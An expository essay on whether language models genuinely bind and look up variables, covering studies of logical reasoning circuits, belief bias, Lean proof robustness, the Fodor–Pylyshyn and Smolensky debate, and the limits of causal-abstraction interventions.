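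The circuit covers only one template. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 logical rules on four models. A typical prompt gives the values of A and B, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. The models had to answer immediately. Two Qwen3 models got about 87% right when the facts came first, but Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B got about 64%. Guessing would give 50%.

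Chen and colleagues identified heads that attend from the expression or the question back to the words "True" and "False" in the facts. In Qwen3-14B, disabling 64 of these heads lowered the correct answer's lead in probability over the wrong one by 0.74, while disabling 64 heads with no identified role raised it by 0.04. The heads were less distinct in the other model families. In Llama, disabling any of the three groups of heads they identified had much the same effect, and Mistral did badly even with random heads disabled.

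Chen and colleagues also describe a lookup in the middle layers that copies truth values to the variables in the expression. Their evidence for this step is weak because it comes from prompts that put the expression before the facts, so the variables in the expression cannot attend to the facts. The study also covers only prompts that a model answered correctly in both of two versions, so it cannot show what happens when deduction fails.

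### When the conclusion is hard to believe

Whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on whether its premises are true. If all pilots are people and all people are blond, it follows that all pilots are blond, even though that is false. People often judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, a tendency called belief bias, and language models can do the same. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found a significant belief bias in most of the models it tested. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Bertolazzi and colleagues had earlier found that models accept plausible conclusions as valid regardless of the logic, and Balappanawar and colleagues found similar effects with propositional rules.

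Nonsense words, by contrast, hardly affected the results in *LogicSkills*. The code experiments showed a similar difference between neutral and misleading names. In both logic and code, the models did not need familiar meanings but had trouble ignoring meanings that suggested a wrong answer.

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) traced how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, completes a syllogism. They gave it the prompt "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and measured whether it gave C a higher probability than B. Early attention heads make B more likely, because B followed "All A are" earlier in the prompt. Other heads detect that B occurs twice. A head in the middle of the network then suppresses B, and later heads copy C to the final position.

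The model thus reaches C partly by ruling out the repeated term. This works with any letters, and the same circuit accounted for the model's performance on all four forms of argument that the model completed with at least 60% accuracy. But the mechanism involves no individual x, and suppressing a repeated term is not a rule of logic. For example, "All A are B. All C are B" also repeats B, but it doesn't establish whether all A are C. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms of argument, so their results don't show whether the circuit would lead the model to conclude wrongly that all A are C.

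The circuit was still necessary with real words. Keeping only its heads active largely restored performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false. The researchers also changed only the subject, A, which should not affect the choice between B and C. This had no effect on average with letters, but with words it lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 0.66 in output score, although the effect varied widely between examples. Kim and colleagues attribute the interference to additional heads that carry knowledge about the world.

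Slightly newer small models had less trouble. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed 99% of the arguments with true premises and 90% of those with false ones. Another solution is to use the model only to translate sentences into formulas, as *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) does. Prover9, a conventional theorem prover, then decides whether the argument is valid. The plausibility of the sentences doesn't affect Prover9, but the model can still translate them incorrectly.

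### Proofs that Lean accepts

AI systems now write mathematical proofs that pass Lean, a program that checks every step. Lean also enforces *scope*, the part of a text in which a variable's name is valid. A simpler version of the raven problem looks like this:

```
theorem rex_is_black (Bird : Type) (Raven Black : Bird → Prop)
    (rex otto : Bird)
    (rule : ∀ x, Raven x → Black x)
    (fact : Raven rex) : Black rex :=
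  rule rex fact
```

The last line is the proof. It applies the rule to Rex, replacing x with `rex` in both places, and supplies the fact that Rex is a raven. Lean would reject `rule otto fact`, because the fact isn't about Otto. It would also reject `rule x fact`, because x exists only inside the rule.

A model whose proofs pass this check can therefore write text in which every variable is bound correctly. This is much better evidence than a yes or no answer. The number of rules may be enough to predict whether a statement is provable, but it isn't enough to write a proof, which has to cite the right premises and apply them to the right objects.

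A proof that Lean accepts doesn't show how the model found it. The model can look up each name internally, adapt a similar proof from its training data, or write down intermediate results and read them back. Lean also filters out failures, so a model that proves a theorem in only 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 64 independent attempts. And proofs often use automatic procedures for arithmetic or simplification, in which case Lean does some of the matching of variables to values.

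If a model relied only on the logical content of a theorem, it should succeed equally often when the theorem is restated. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov et al., 2026) tested this with about 5,700 versions of 488 problems, using Lean to confirm that each version was equivalent to the original. Small open models had 64 attempts at each problem. On one half of the problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 79.5% of the originals and 75.3% of the restatements. On the other half, it solved 66.8% and 64.8%. Results for some individual theorems differed far more, including theorems that the model failed to prove in 64 attempts but proved every time in another form.

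Newer tests give similar results. In *MathAdv* (2026), experts rewrote problems by hand. Most models solved the original and failed the rewritten version more often than the reverse, though the numbers were small.

These failures may be unrelated to binding, because restating a theorem can change which proof works, even if the change looks trivial. Lean treats n + 1 and 1 + n as different expressions, so a one-line proof about the first may fail for the second. Olejniczak and colleagues renamed variables in about a fifth of their versions, but always alongside another change, and they don't report the effect of renaming separately. Renaming only the x inside a rule such as `∀ x, Raven x → Black x` would be a cleaner test, because the original and renamed statements are identical in Lean and the same proof works for both.

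## What would make a learned mechanism genuine, and can interventions show it?

Philosophers and psychologists argued about whether neural networks could bind variables, and what it would mean if they did, long before Transformers. The best-known argument against networks is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which criticizes connectionism, the program of modeling the mind with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn defend what they call Classical models, which have two defining features. Their representations have parts, so the expression A&B literally contains the expression A. Their operations depend on that structure, so a rule that turns P&Q into P works for any expressions in place of P and Q, however long.

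In the kind of network they criticize, one node stands for A&B, another stands for A, and a connection lets the first activate the second. The A&B node has no parts corresponding to the "A" and "B" in its label. Inferring C from C&D would take another connection, and the network could have one connection without the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn think human thought is always *systematic*. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had memorized a phrase book might know only one of the two. They infer from this systematicity that thoughts, like sentences, consist of reusable parts. Programs allow a similar test, since a system that can look up k after k=2 and d=7 should also be able to look it up after k=7 and d=2.

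Gary Marcus made a related argument about variables in the late 1990s. In Wu and colleagues' summary of this position, networks might behave systematically, but only by implementing a classical architecture with explicit operations for binding. Marcus expected networks without such operations to generalize badly. A simple example is a network where each name has its own input unit, which is 1 if the name is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient on a connection leaving that unit is proportional to the unit's activity, so if a name never occurs in training, its connections get no gradient and nothing the network learns about other names carries over to it.

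Together these arguments form a dilemma, which *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) states and then disputes. If a network only associates unstructured representations, it can't explain much of cognition. If its representations are structured, it only shows how to implement a Classical model and adds nothing to the theory of the mind.

### Binding by multiplication

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that there were no serious proposals for giving networks structured representations. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that researchers had made many attempts, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Smolensky (1990) offered a general method for representing structure in networks in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*.

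The matrix M that stored k=2 and d=7 by multiplying name and digit vectors was a simple case of this method. Smolensky calls the variable a *role* and its value a *filler*, and binds them with the *tensor product* of their vectors, written ⊗, which contains every number in one vector multiplied by every number in the other. Here is the calculation for the same two assignments, this time with name vectors that overlap:

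```
k = (1, 0)          two   = (1, 0, 1)
d = (0.6, 0.8)      seven = (0, 1, 1)

k ⊗ two    =   1    0    1
               0    0    0

d ⊗ seven  =   0   0.6  0.6
               0   0.8  0.8

sum        =   1   0.6  1.6
               0   0.8  0.8
```

The dot product of **k** and **d** is 0.6, so looking up k also returns part of **seven**. Multiplying the sum by **k** gives (1, 0.6, 1.6), which is **two** plus 0.6 times **seven**.

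The query (1, −0.75) removes the leak because its dot product is 1 with **k** and 0 with **d**. Multiplying the first row of the sum by 1 and the second by −0.75, then adding the results, gives (1, 0, 1), which is exactly **two**. The corresponding query for d, (0, 1.25), gives (0, 1, 1), which is **seven**.

Exact queries exist as long as the name vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many dimensions as names. With three names in two dimensions, some lookups would also return part of another name's value. A value can also be a variable, so the sum could include **j** ⊗ **k** for the line j=k. Looking up j would return **k**, which then provides the next query.

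Adding can still lose information when a memory holds more than one structure. If a memory stores the strings "ax" and "by" by binding each letter to its position and adding the bindings, it holds the same sum as it would for "ay" and "bx". Two functions that both use the variables k and j would cause the same problem, because the sum wouldn't show which values belong to the same function. Smolensky's method allows products of three or more vectors, so one could fix this by multiplying each binding by a vector for its function.

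### Is that merely an implementation?

A tensor product has structure, but it doesn't clearly have parts in the Classical sense. The 1.6 in the example combines 1 from k=2 with 0.6 from d=7, so no group of cells holds the first assignment alone. Fodor and Pylyshyn require the symbols to have physical counterparts that cause the system's behavior. A strict reader could say that the sum contains no such counterpart of k=2, but on a more relaxed reading it does. Replacing **two** with another value changes what a query for k returns and leaves d unchanged, which is the kind of causal role that matters to a programmer.

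Smolensky argues that networks should process structured vectors in their usual way, by weighing many soft constraints in parallel. Symbolic rules then describe the processing only approximately. He rejects using networks only to implement symbolic systems, which would make those systems faster and more tolerant of hardware faults but "just as brittle".

Smolensky and colleagues give symbols more credit in their later work on compiling symbolic programs into Transformers. They write that finding mechanisms like theirs in trained language models would vindicate symbolic theory and show that such mechanisms can emerge from learning on data, something purely symbolic systems have yet to achieve.

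*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an experimental reply to Marcus. In a task from psychology, a subject is given two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for two circles and two squares, because both pairs match, and also for a circle with a square and a star with a moon, because neither pair matches. Geiger and other co-authors found in 2023 that networks with ordinary training could generalize as the task requires if each object was represented by a distributed vector, spread across many units. The example of separate input units no longer applies, because even a new object activates connections that training has already adjusted.

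A follow-up study found that the trained network used a symbolic-looking method, comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the two results. This partly supports Marcus's point, because the network generalized and also implemented operations over variables, although nobody had built those operations in.

A Transformer that "merely implements a lookup" does look up variables. The word "merely" matters to someone who wants a theory of the mind and thinks hardware is irrelevant to it. Even so, how a network implements a lookup can affect its behavior, as when language models return the value of a neighboring item in a long list. Fodor and Pylyshyn would attribute such errors to the interaction between a symbolic program and the medium it runs in, while Smolensky would see them as a sign that the symbolic description was always approximate.

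### Five conditions

The dispute suggests five conditions for a genuine lookup mechanism:

1. *Independence from content.* The operation works the same way whatever the name and the value are.
2. *Reuse.* One mechanism serves all variables, and the query determines which value it returns.
3. *Composition.* The result of one lookup can feed the next, so the mechanism can follow chains.
4. *Causal role.* Changing the stored binding changes the answer in the way a lookup would.
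5. *Reach.* The mechanism works outside the range of the training data.

The first two restate structure-sensitive rules and systematicity for programs. It helps to try all five on cases where the verdict is clear before applying them to a trained network:

| Condition | First-line rule | Hand-built two-head lookup | Wu and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from content | Yes, it copies any digit | Yes | Largely: handles unseen name–digit pairs, and swaps of names or digits alone mostly work |
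| Reuse | No, it ignores the query | Yes | Yes for later lines, where one head serves two different hops; no for most chains from line 1 |
| Composition | No | No, it makes one hop | Yes |
| Causal role | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the route is unclear for four hops |
| Reach | Only while the answer stays on line 1 | Yes, until attention becomes too diffuse | Up to 13 hops, but fails on line 1 when program length changes |

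The first-line rule fully meets two conditions, including the causal one, since the digit on line 1 does cause the answer. The reuse condition is the only one that rules it out in every program.

The hand-built lookup retrieves the value bound to a name even though it fails on composition, so composition is better understood as a condition for following references than for binding. The network in *Assign and Add* is in the same position, since its variables always hold numbers.

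Reach is the hardest condition to apply fairly, because every physical system has limits. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that people can't understand sentences of unlimited length. But people do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that they know the rules and lack the resources. Similarly, a Turing machine can get more tape without any change to its program. In the networks of the 1980s, however, adding memory meant adding units, which made a different network.

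Transformers fall between these cases. A longer text gives them more positions for storing bindings without changing their weights, so their memory can grow somewhat like a tape, but their number of layers is fixed. Writing out intermediate steps gets around that limit, much as pencil and paper do for a person. If a model fails on a long chain in a single pass but follows it correctly when it writes out the steps, the failure is poor evidence that it lacks the operation. Failure on short chains after a harmless change to the program is stronger evidence, because a lack of layers can't explain it.

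### All-or-nothing or a matter of degree?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument favors counting a mechanism as a rule only if it has no arbitrary exceptions. The rule they describe turns P&Q into P for every expression, and they maintain that nobody's understanding of English has arbitrary gaps. On this view, a lookup that fails for one letter of the alphabet is just a large collection of associations. The network in *Assign and Add* had such a lookup for thousands of training steps.

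One reason to treat genuineness as a matter of degree is that attention's softmax weights vary continuously, so no step in training turns a blend of values into a clean retrieval. Swapping only the names in Wu and colleagues' network succeeded 87% of the time, and it would be odd if a mechanism became genuine at some particular success rate.

Geiger and colleagues raise a further difficulty for the strict view. Suppose a network follows an algorithm on every input but one. Strictly speaking, it implements a slightly different algorithm that includes the exception, so its wrong answer on that input doesn't count as a mistake. We can say the network *misrepresents* something only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, which fits slightly less well. They require a representation to carry information, the system to use that information, and misrepresentation to be possible.

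The two views are compatible once the inputs are specified. For a given class of programs, whether the query determines the answer is close to a yes-or-no question, but the size of that class and the mechanism's reliability within it are matters of degree. Wu and colleagues' network has a genuine lookup for chains that start below line 1 but relies on a shortcut for most chains that start on line 1. Describing the network as "mostly genuine" would hide this difference, which is the most useful finding.

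### How a swap supports an algorithm

The task with two pairs also shows what an intervention can establish. Here are two algorithms that always give the same answer:

```
Algorithm 1                        Algorithm 2
B1 = does the first pair match?    D1 = does the first pair match?
B2 = does the second pair match?   D2 = final answer, from all four objects
answer = (B1 equals B2)            answer = D2
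```

Suppose the first pair matches in the base input and the second doesn't, so both algorithms answer no. In a counterfactual input, the first pair doesn't match, and we copy only that result into the base run. In Algorithm 1, this changes B1 from yes to no, which makes it equal to B2, so the answer becomes yes. In Algorithm 2, changing D1 doesn't change the answer, because no later step uses D1.

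The swap can distinguish these algorithms, which ordinary tests can't do. If a network's answers flip as Algorithm 1 predicts across many such pairs of inputs, that is evidence that the network computes B1 and uses it. A probe could not provide this evidence, because it would find the result of the first comparison under either algorithm.

In a trained network, B1 rarely has neurons of its own. Geiger and his co-authors found no set of neurons in their network that matched it, but they found a match after rotating the vector space. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, trains the rotation by gradient descent until swaps in the new coordinates produce the answers the algorithm predicts. Steele and colleagues used this method to find their router. However, training the rotation may create a match rather than discover one already in the network.

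### When the mapping does the work

Algorithm 2 can pass as Algorithm 1 if the researcher may relabel its variables freely. The researcher can use "B1" as another name for D1 and define "B2" as whether D1 equals D2. These labels are always correct. In the base input, for example, D1 is yes and D2 is no, so B2 is correctly no.

Repeating the swap in the new labels changes B1 to no and leaves B2 at no. Converting back, D1 is no and D2 must differ from it, so D2 is now yes. The answer changes from no to yes, as Algorithm 1 predicts. But D1 is still unused, and the answer changed because the conversion itself computed the new answer and put it into D2.

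Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is a general problem. If the mapping can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
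- Every output is reachable from every layer by some choice of activations.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Because each layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and output activations that produce it.

The experiments are more worrying than the theorem, because they include networks that can't do the task. One task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the two names appear. Sutter and colleagues trained neural networks as flexible mappings for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The mappings reached perfect interchange intervention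 accuracy even on models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

A linear mapping's score followed that model's actual ability much more closely and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. But linear mappings aren't completely reliable either. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, which suggests that the mapping had learned some of the task.

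Researchers studying probes had already faced the same trade-off. A simple probe may miss information that a model encodes in a complicated way, while a powerful one may learn to compute the information itself instead of reading it from the model. Researchers proposed several remedies, such as testing whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels equally well or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but they never agreed on a principled way to choose a probe. Interventions can show whether a model uses the information, but they don't settle how flexible the tool used to find it should be.

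### Waking a dormant pathway

Even a linear swap can mislead. Suppose that part of a vector has two coordinates. The first is −1 or +1 depending on a variable's value. Later layers use only the second, which is 0 on every ordinary input. The base vector is (−1, 0) and the counterfactual vector is (1, 0).

Swapping the whole vector doesn't change the answer, because the second coordinate is still 0. But suppose the search has settled on the diagonal direction, in which both coordinates increase together. Moving the base vector along the diagonal until it matches the counterfactual in that direction gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active, and the answer may change. The swap has used information that doesn't affect the network's answer to activate a pathway that was inactive.

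Sutter and colleagues cite work by Makelov and others on such "interpretability illusions", along with published counterarguments. These cases are hard to judge partly because the second coordinate, though "dormant" on the inputs tested, might be active on others. It could then be part of a real backup mechanism.

The example also suggests comparing the subspace swap with a swap of the whole vector. An effect that appears only in the subspace is suspicious. The lookback experiments on Llama-3-70B pass this check at the last step, where both kinds of swap had the same effects. The evidence from Wu and colleagues has a different strength, which is that they did not optimize for the swaps to succeed. They used classifiers to choose the components for names and digits, without training them to change the network's answers.

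### Restricting the mapping and predicting new cases

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear mappings. That would stop Algorithm 2 from passing as Algorithm 1, because equality between two yes-or-no values is not a linear function of them. The restriction also has some justification in a Transformer. Attention heads use learned matrices to read from the residual stream, so a head could plausibly pick out a variable that a linear mapping can isolate.

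But the restriction to linear mappings could exclude real mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in "onion" form. The direction of a vector gives the symbol, and its magnitude gives the symbol's position, so no linear mapping separates the positions. As of their paper, nobody had found a causal variable encoded non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. This is only modest evidence that none exist, because most searches assume linearity.

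Geiger and colleagues largely accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a very contrived mapping, because the mapping lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm predicts. But the mapping may not provide a good explanation, which should predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody used to find the mapping. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, the same method should work with arrows as soon as the child can tell up from down.

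Sutter and colleagues' results support this standard. Their flexible mapping failed when the test sentences contained different people's names from the training sentences, because it had fitted particular names instead of finding a variable for their order. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study in which causal variables found with linear mappings helped predict when language models would answer variants of a task correctly. In one task, a model must say whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant could state the price in Turkish lira.

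Steele and colleagues designed their experiments on settings with this objection in mind. They used only linear subspaces, and counted a trained subspace's effect only to the extent that it exceeded the effects of a random subspace and a cruder swap. The transfer between settings is further evidence, because a mapping that had only memorized its training examples would not be expected to work for beliefs after training on hypothetical situations.

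To run a similar test on assignment programs, a researcher could fit a linear mapping on half the letters and on chains of one or two hops, freeze it, and then use it to predict the result of each swap for the other letters and for longer chains. The same procedure should fail on an untrained network. The researcher should also predict the trained network's mistakes. If the network combines a lookup with a first-line rule that depends on distance, moving line 1 closer to the query should break the rule, and adding irrelevant tokens to restore the usual distance should make it work again.
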